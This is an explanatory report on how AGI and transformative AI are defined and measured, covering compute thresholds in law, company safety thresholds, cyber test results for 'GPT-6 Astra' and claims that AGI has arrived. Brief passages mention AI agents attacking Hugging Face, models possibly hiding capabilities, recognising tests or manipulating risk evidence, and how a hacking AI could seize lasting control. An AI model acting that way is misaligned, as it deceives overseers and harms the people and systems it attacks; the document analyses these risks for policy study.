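Employment figures are an even less direct measure of what AI can do, because companies hire and fire people for many other reasons. The Burning Glass Institute's *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* describes AI as making office careers harder to start while creating new ways for some workers to move between jobs. An effect on beginners is easy to miss because layoff counts leave out people who were never hired.

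Even a clear fall in office hiring would not show that AI was the cause, because high interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years can also reduce hiring. The timing of the fall would help a little in identifying the cause. As late as October 2025, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so AI was probably not doing many people's whole jobs before then. But some employers may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, and hiring could then fall even if they are wrong.

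Layoffs that companies blame on AI look like more direct evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026. That is a small share of all layoffs, since US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out companies that do not mention AI, and it may include some that blame AI to avoid admitting weak sales.

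AI can also increase demand for some human work. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Total employment could therefore stay steady even as AI changed a great deal of work. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms or occupations that adopted it at different times.

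### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about risk pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as people thousands of years ago but far more powerful, because they have better technology and institutions. By this reasoning, a very capable AI system has little power until people build products around it, trust those products and reorganise their work to use them.

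Each of these steps takes time. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious, especially where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same argument to loss of control. They expect people to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so people should notice a system that behaves badly before it has much power.

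However, AI systems can gain some kinds of power without anyone's consent, just as a computer worm can spread without anyone choosing to install it. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although Hugging Face had not decided to use them. Hospitals, banks and power stations already have networked computers, so an AI system that is good enough at hacking can affect them before they adopt any AI. An AI company can also use its best models for its own research without waiting for customers. Slow adoption may even make attacks easier, because a criminal can start using a new model the same day, while a hospital may need a year to approve a defensive tool.

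Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously, and they recommend strengthening defences around possible targets, partly with AI. Their argument is stronger for lasting control than for sudden damage. A system that has broken into a power company can cause a blackout, but to keep control it needs electricity, chips, repairs and people or robots to carry out its instructions. These are easier to get in a society that has already handed much of its work to AI. Slow adoption therefore gives some protection against a permanent takeover, but much less against a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

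### Seeing the change coming

Nobody can confirm that transformative AI has arrived until its effects have occurred, and even then people may be slow to recognize them. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began. Such a delay matters little to historians, but a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs a definition it can apply beforehand.

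One remedy is to measure what AI could do if people used it, as the Remote Labor Index does. A business can't hand over a project that AI can't complete, so the index's automation rate should rise before businesses replace workers. But nobody knows how long before, and the rate could reach 80% while clients still wanted to talk to a person. Ordinary benchmarks are worse guides because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

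Output and employment can also give false reassurance because human bottlenecks can delay the effects of automation. Windfall Trust reports on a theory that automation will arrive later but faster than expected, and such bottlenecks could produce that pattern. In the formula above, output rises by no more than 26% however good the AI half becomes. If AI then takes over the human half, the limit disappears. Someone watching only releases or growth would see little change until the last bottleneck was removed.

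A better early sign would be how many stages of a process still need a person, and how long work waits at those stages. Demirer and colleagues already separate writing code from reviewing and releasing it. Researchers could do the same for drug development or for the scientific work in Karnofsky's PASTA. In drug development, a fall in the number of stages that need a person would be visible before any new drug reached patients.

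## Thresholds in laws, contracts and company policies

Laws about dangerous AI need a threshold that officials can check while a model is still in training or newly released. Legislators in Europe and the United States based theirs on how much computation is used in training. AI companies base their policies on what their models can do. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract in which large sums of money depended on the arrival of AGI.

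### Training computation in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days |
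| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended in 2026, in force from January 2027) | Close to California's | Similar, but with incident reports due within 72 hours |

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and another four to learn from. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

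The EU Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, as does the definition of frontier AI that governments adopted at Bletchley Park.

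Training computation has practical advantages as a legal trigger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. More computation has generally produced more capable models. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

10²⁵ operations is no longer a large amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models at the end of 2025 could do about that many useful operations in a day. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.7 × 10²³, or a twenty-seventh as many. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can also be more capable than the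 amount of computation used to train it suggests.

The training total also doesn't reflect what happens after training. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with no further training. The total doesn't include the number of copies a company can run either.

These weaknesses matter less if a threshold only determines who has to run tests, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it just has some extra paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, since it may trigger no duties. California's revenue test has a similar gap, because a well-funded start-up that has trained a huge model but sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties.

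SB 53 also defines the "catastrophic risk" it aims to prevent as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI uses a damage threshold of $1 trillion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves compliance with SB 53's definition to separate documents. A company could therefore report a risk that is catastrophic under California's law but not under its own policy.

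### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated reason is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the older term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The order sets no minimum level of ability. It applies the new name to everything that already counts as AI under federal law, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. A program that recommends films qualifies under this definition, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform people in virtually every field.

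The executive order telling US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" leaves the wording of existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged for now, according to a law firm alert, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The definition could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

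Not everyone has adopted the name. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. The choice of definition could matter legally, because Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would also outlaw systems that recommend films.

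On the same day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Its controls apply to frontier models in general, so a company can adopt them without first deciding whether its model is dangerous.

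Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit recursive self-improvement. That limit would need a definition of recursive self-improvement, and the companies' own policies include some detailed attempts at one.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

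OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the five criteria the company used to choose these areas: the risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. The last criterion probably excludes gradual harms such as a slow loss of jobs.

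Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last depends partly on how a system is used, because it applies only if people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more permissions.

The following examples show how specific the thresholds are:

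- **Cyberattack (OpenAI, Critical):** The model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected systems that society depends on, with no person helping. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.
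- **Biological weapons (Anthropic, the higher threshold):** The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons with catastrophic potential. A well-funded team could then do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.
- **AI research (Anthropic):** The models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

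Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons covers systems that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. This is close to Amodei's example of an AI system coaching a disturbed loner, and a system could meet the threshold with much less capability than a "country of geniuses".

In the AI research threshold, "doubling" means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the company achieves that gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double progress.

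One way AI could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost as people.

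Because of these differences, the same model could meet one company's threshold but not the other's. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the model could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup, 1.9 times, is close to Anthropic's threshold but too uncertain to show whether the company has reached it. METR also used a different baseline. It compared recent progress with the preceding year and a half, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

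Anthropic may already have acted on one of its thresholds. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item that cites the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of its policy by November. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was then criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. This criticism suggests that the research threshold was involved, but doesn't establish it.

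Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stop when it crosses a threshold. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the company's plans include logging all critical AI development work and publishing risk reports for outside experts to review. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that each developer make a strong argument that its models won't make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

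Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, because if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but any competing company could make it, and it weakens the thresholds as limits.

The thresholds also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and still listed the July version as the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on revised thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. OpenAI began rewriting its framework that month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Revisions can correct mistakes, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has become safer or the standard has changed.

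### From test to verdict

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that early tests meant the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1, after more tests, that the model met the threshold. The company released Astra two days later with additional safeguards.

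In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided outside evidence. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing the network and did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

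Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run.

The institute thinks these results support the part of OpenAI's Critical rating about carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. They are weaker evidence for the part about "many" critical systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

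Even for the first part, the test doesn't fully match the threshold. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test therefore doesn't show that Astra could get into such a network from outside or avoid an alert security team. The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. That is the right test for a capability threshold and for what someone who stole the model might be able to do.

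Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

### Showing that a model falls short

Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold is usually easier than showing that it hasn't. If the threshold is the ability to do a task, a few genuine successes may be enough. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. The AI Security Institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

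The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of success on each independent attempt. It has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so testers could miss its ability. Yet an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success.

A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's August report uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic's policy adds that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, evaluators will have to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

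Companies have dealt with this problem by acting before they are sure. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic took a similar approach to biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A company that acts early may spend money on safeguards its model doesn't need, but that seems reasonable for dangers on the scale of a pandemic.

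### When AGI was worth money

In the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to conclude that it had and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than whether a system can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people buy. A system that outperformed everyone could still lose money if it cost too much to run or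 had strong competitors.

In October 2025, the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's research methods at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have kept either company from deciding alone, but it would still have needed a definition of AGI. Under the Charter's wording, for example, it would have had to decide whether "most" work means most tasks or most jobs.

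In April 2026 the companies changed these terms so that they no longer depend on technical progress. OpenAI's revenue payments now run until 2030. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

Five months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, the experts would have had to review a formal declaration, with a large sum at stake. Under the new terms, the announcement did not affect the payments. OpenAI therefore risked less by making it, although a company may still hope that such an announcement will attract customers and investors.

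People drafting contracts favour events that neither side can dispute, which is why the two companies ended up with dates. A safety policy can't use dates this way, because its thresholds have to describe what an AI system can do. Crossing a threshold can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. The company that bears these costs also writes the threshold and runs many of the tests. OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, which shows that a developer can reach an inconvenient verdict about its own model. But outsiders have better reason to trust a verdict when someone with no stake in the release, such as the AI Security Institute, can test the model too.

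## The claim that such systems already exist

When OpenAI announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, people had already been saying for three years that AGI existed. The earlier claims were about much weaker systems, but they came with definitions and arguments that the later claims lack.

### General since 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued in October 2023 that the chatbots of the time were the first true examples of AGI. Their argument has two premises:

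- A system is generally intelligent if it performs competently on a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody trained it for.
- Models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude do this.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which these models are general. The models cover any topic people have written about online, do many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and, in some cases, handle images and sound as well as text. They can also learn a new task from a description or a few examples. For instance, a user could explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate, and ask for more pairs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think this ability is especially important because it extends a model's range to anything a user can describe. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments.

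The argument depends on what "competently" means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig apply it to nearly any information task that people can do, that can be posed in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. That leaves out work whose quality is hard to measure. Even on measurable tasks, *A Definition of AGI* later gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning about new problems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also concede that passing a law exam does not qualify a model to be a lawyer, since developers often tune models to the kinds of question on the test. Their claim about competence is therefore doubtful for the models of 2023, though much easier to defend for those of 2026.

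Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser in September that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

### The same evidence we accept from people

In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They add that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

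Chen and colleagues point out that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We also don't expect them to know everything or to avoid mistakes. Language models now behave in ways that would be more than enough to convince us if a person did the same. They conclude that we should either credit the models with general intelligence or admit to a double standard.

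Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They claim only that the models of early 2026 meet the two lower tiers, and they don't think general intelligence requires the superhuman one.

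The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that an enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also thinks we can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and in a machine, because we know that other people produce it in roughly the way we do.

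The look-up table shows that intelligence can't be defined as behaviour, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Maudlin says that only the table's programmers were intelligent, which is hard to apply to the Navier–Stokes proof because nobody at OpenAI knew the proof beforehand. His other point is stronger, since GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but had no long-term memory, which showed that doing well on some tasks tells us less about a machine's other abilities than it would about a person's.

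Daniel Story, another commenter, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition partway through. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, they call this a bias towards humans. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent. That is a good reason to leave physical skills out of the definition, but they should state this exclusion explicitly.

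In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence, arguing that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't mean that they reason abstractly. In one experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers. This is a better objection than the pigeon example because it identifies a situation in which the models behave differently from people.

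Later results have weakened parts of their reply. They discounted AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because few people had heard of them. Obscurity can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, since that problem was one of the most famous in mathematics. They also wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but by November the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

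### An era without a definition

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a less definite claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but no such moment had come. He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

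In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about history, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era. Such a claim can be true even if the first example is poor, but it is hard to refute because it doesn't define what Astra has to be able to do.

Brockman had been more specific a few months earlier. Notes on an interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quote him as expecting AGI "within the next couple years". He said it would still be uneven, but even at its weakest it would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. The published results don't show that Astra meets this standard, and it failed most of the routine office tasks on AutomationBench.

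Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, three days after the launch. He said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026) and promised 400,000 more (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, in an interview reported in Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). TechSpot (2026) notes that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw at the time, and suspects that both declarations were meant to sell chips. That motive would not make him wrong, but AGI can't have arrived in both March and September unless the term's meaning changed in between. Nobody can check either claim, because he gave no definition.

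### What the tests can settle

AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's results with the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Researchers have not agreed on any of these tests. The evidence on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, comes from earlier GPT models. Erika Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 study took one of them, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Since the real people usually lost, the test probably measures something other than intelligence.

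The comparison also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from the system's design. That was demanding when programmers understood their programs. It may be too easy now, because "we do not understand why we were successful", as Bergen says of language models. Other proposed tests are harder for language models to pass. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which no language model can do without a robot.

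AGI Society's comparison shows that there is too little evidence to support an unqualified claim that Astra is AGI, since some proposed kinds of ability have not been tested on it. The comparison doesn't show that Astra falls short of AGI.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". A general intelligence should be able to explore, set goals and plan as the games require, but a system could do this in small games and still fail elsewhere. Current systems have not yet passed even this test by ARC Prize's standard, because none has mastered the games in the Standard harness.

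Toby Walsh told Information Age that the games measure only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. He doubts that Astra has matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and expects that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things better. Chen and colleagues would reply that no individual person has every human ability either. That reply is convincing for rare skills such as speaking Finnish, but less so for Walsh's example, since almost every adult can do what an eight-year-old can. Walsh's claim about eight-year-olds is a prediction for now, because he did not name a task.

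### Ten tasks and a bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus judges AGI by ten tasks from a bet he made around the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 10 in 11 chance (about 91%) of succeeding.

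According to an anonymous summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus said that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria. It is harder to say whether a system has to meet eight of them to be AGI. Three of the criteria are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. A system may miss only two criteria, so it has to meet at least one of these three. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that this is closer to superintelligence and that hardly anyone alive could do it.

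According to the terms of the bet, the tasks come from two essays in which Marcus proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence "on par with leading humans". Completing eight of the tasks would be very good evidence that a system has general intelligence, but a system that completed only two might still be AGI by a more modest definition, such as matching an educated adult.

### Creativity and efficiency

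Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. His objection assumes that general intelligence includes originality, which seems reasonable, but it is unclear how much originality he requires. Bauschard describes a very demanding test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, a test that almost no physicist of the time would have passed.

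The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against Goertzel's view of AI in general, because finding it required something no mathematician had thought of. Astra did not find the proof, so it is not evidence about Astra. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a narrower version of the objection. According to Bauschard, Knoop accepts that Astra can make sense of unfamiliar surroundings and pursue goals in them, but sees no evidence that it can invent new concepts or research programmes. ARC Prize plans to focus its next test on this kind of invention.

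Joscha Bach objects that current systems have to read too much in order to learn and use too much computing power for even the simplest query. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. This reply is convincing if intelligence means what a system can do now, but Bach means how well it learns. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject his criterion, because they think a system that passes a good test should count however it works.

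Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answer Bach's objection. It still holds for building a model, which takes far more training than any person receives, but not for how quickly the finished model learns a new game. Slow training is also little reason to think a model is safe, since one that has already learned to hack doesn't need to learn it again.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI to suit itself. Forrester thinks Marcus has raised the standard. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which demand much more than that. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say others have lowered the standard by replacing flexible competence in unfamiliar situations with benchmark scores or economic value. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General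 Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) had already accused Agüera y Arcas of the same thing.

Musser finds some truth in both charges. Researchers used to change what they thought distinguished people from machines whenever a program won at chess or Go, and AI companies are now trying to remove the distinction. Going back to the original meaning of "artificial general intelligence" doesn't help much, because Mark Gubrud already meant something different by it than Goertzel's group did.

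A more useful question is when each party set its standard. Marcus agreed to his ten tasks well before Astra existed, and before he helped write *A Definition of AGI*. Critics can fairly fault him for using two standards, but not for inventing a new one after seeing Astra's results. ARC Prize also said in advance what its test would not prove. It keeps replacing its tests as AI systems master them, but its definition of AGI has stayed the same. Forrester published its low standard a year before Astra. Huang has no standard to compare, and Brockman's description in the spring was considerably more demanding than his talk of an era in September.

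### One claim, five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI already outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks and is therefore AGI. This claim is a simplified version of a common argument, not a quotation. The paper groups definitions of AGI into five families by what counts as an achievement under each. Its verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The table lists them, along with what has changed since.

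| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be true, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | Much higher scores on many benchmarks |
| Replacing human work | Undecided without evidence of replacement | The best agents complete about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Level on a scale of skill and breadth | Not yet, because Google DeepMind rated models "Emerging" | The 2025 revision of the scale left the old ratings in place |
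| A humanlike mental profile | False, mainly because of poor long-term memory | No published score for Astra |
| Efficient learning | False, as the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | 79% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |

Only definitions based on task performance can support the claim. Aguilera Briones also rated each family of definitions on whether it provides a usable test, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies whom to compare with, and keeps its rules stable over time. Task performance got a middling rating for the test and the lowest rating on the other four criteria. People who make the claim can choose the tasks after seeing which ones the system does well.

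The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. The comparison covers only performance on selected tasks, but such an adult can also remember what happened last week and learn an unfamiliar game.

Supporters of the claim can answer that the other definitions are too strict. If a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it seems odd to disqualify it over its memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has merit, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and that people should make that argument openly. The later evidence weakens the paper's conclusion about efficient learning more than its other conclusions.

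### Whether anyone claims powerful AI

None of the arrival claims described above implies that powerful AI exists in Amodei's sense. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat superintelligence as "a whole other project", and Chen and colleagues complain that people confuse it with general intelligence. Brockman spoke only of most people's threshold for AGI. All of them could be right even if no system is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields or able to work alone for weeks.

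The US government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", is not evidence that more powerful systems exist, because the executive order applies it to everything that already counted as AI. When Amodei described the risks of powerful AI in January 2026, he wrote about it as something still to come. In November he said that AI could not yet build its successor without human help.

### Refusing the question

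Some people think it is a mistake to ask whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI is "a very poorly defined" term, not long before his company announced the AGI era. Aguilera Briones describes a similar position, that the term is useful as rhetoric but has no analytical content. A company that takes this position can benefit from the term without having to defend a definition of it.

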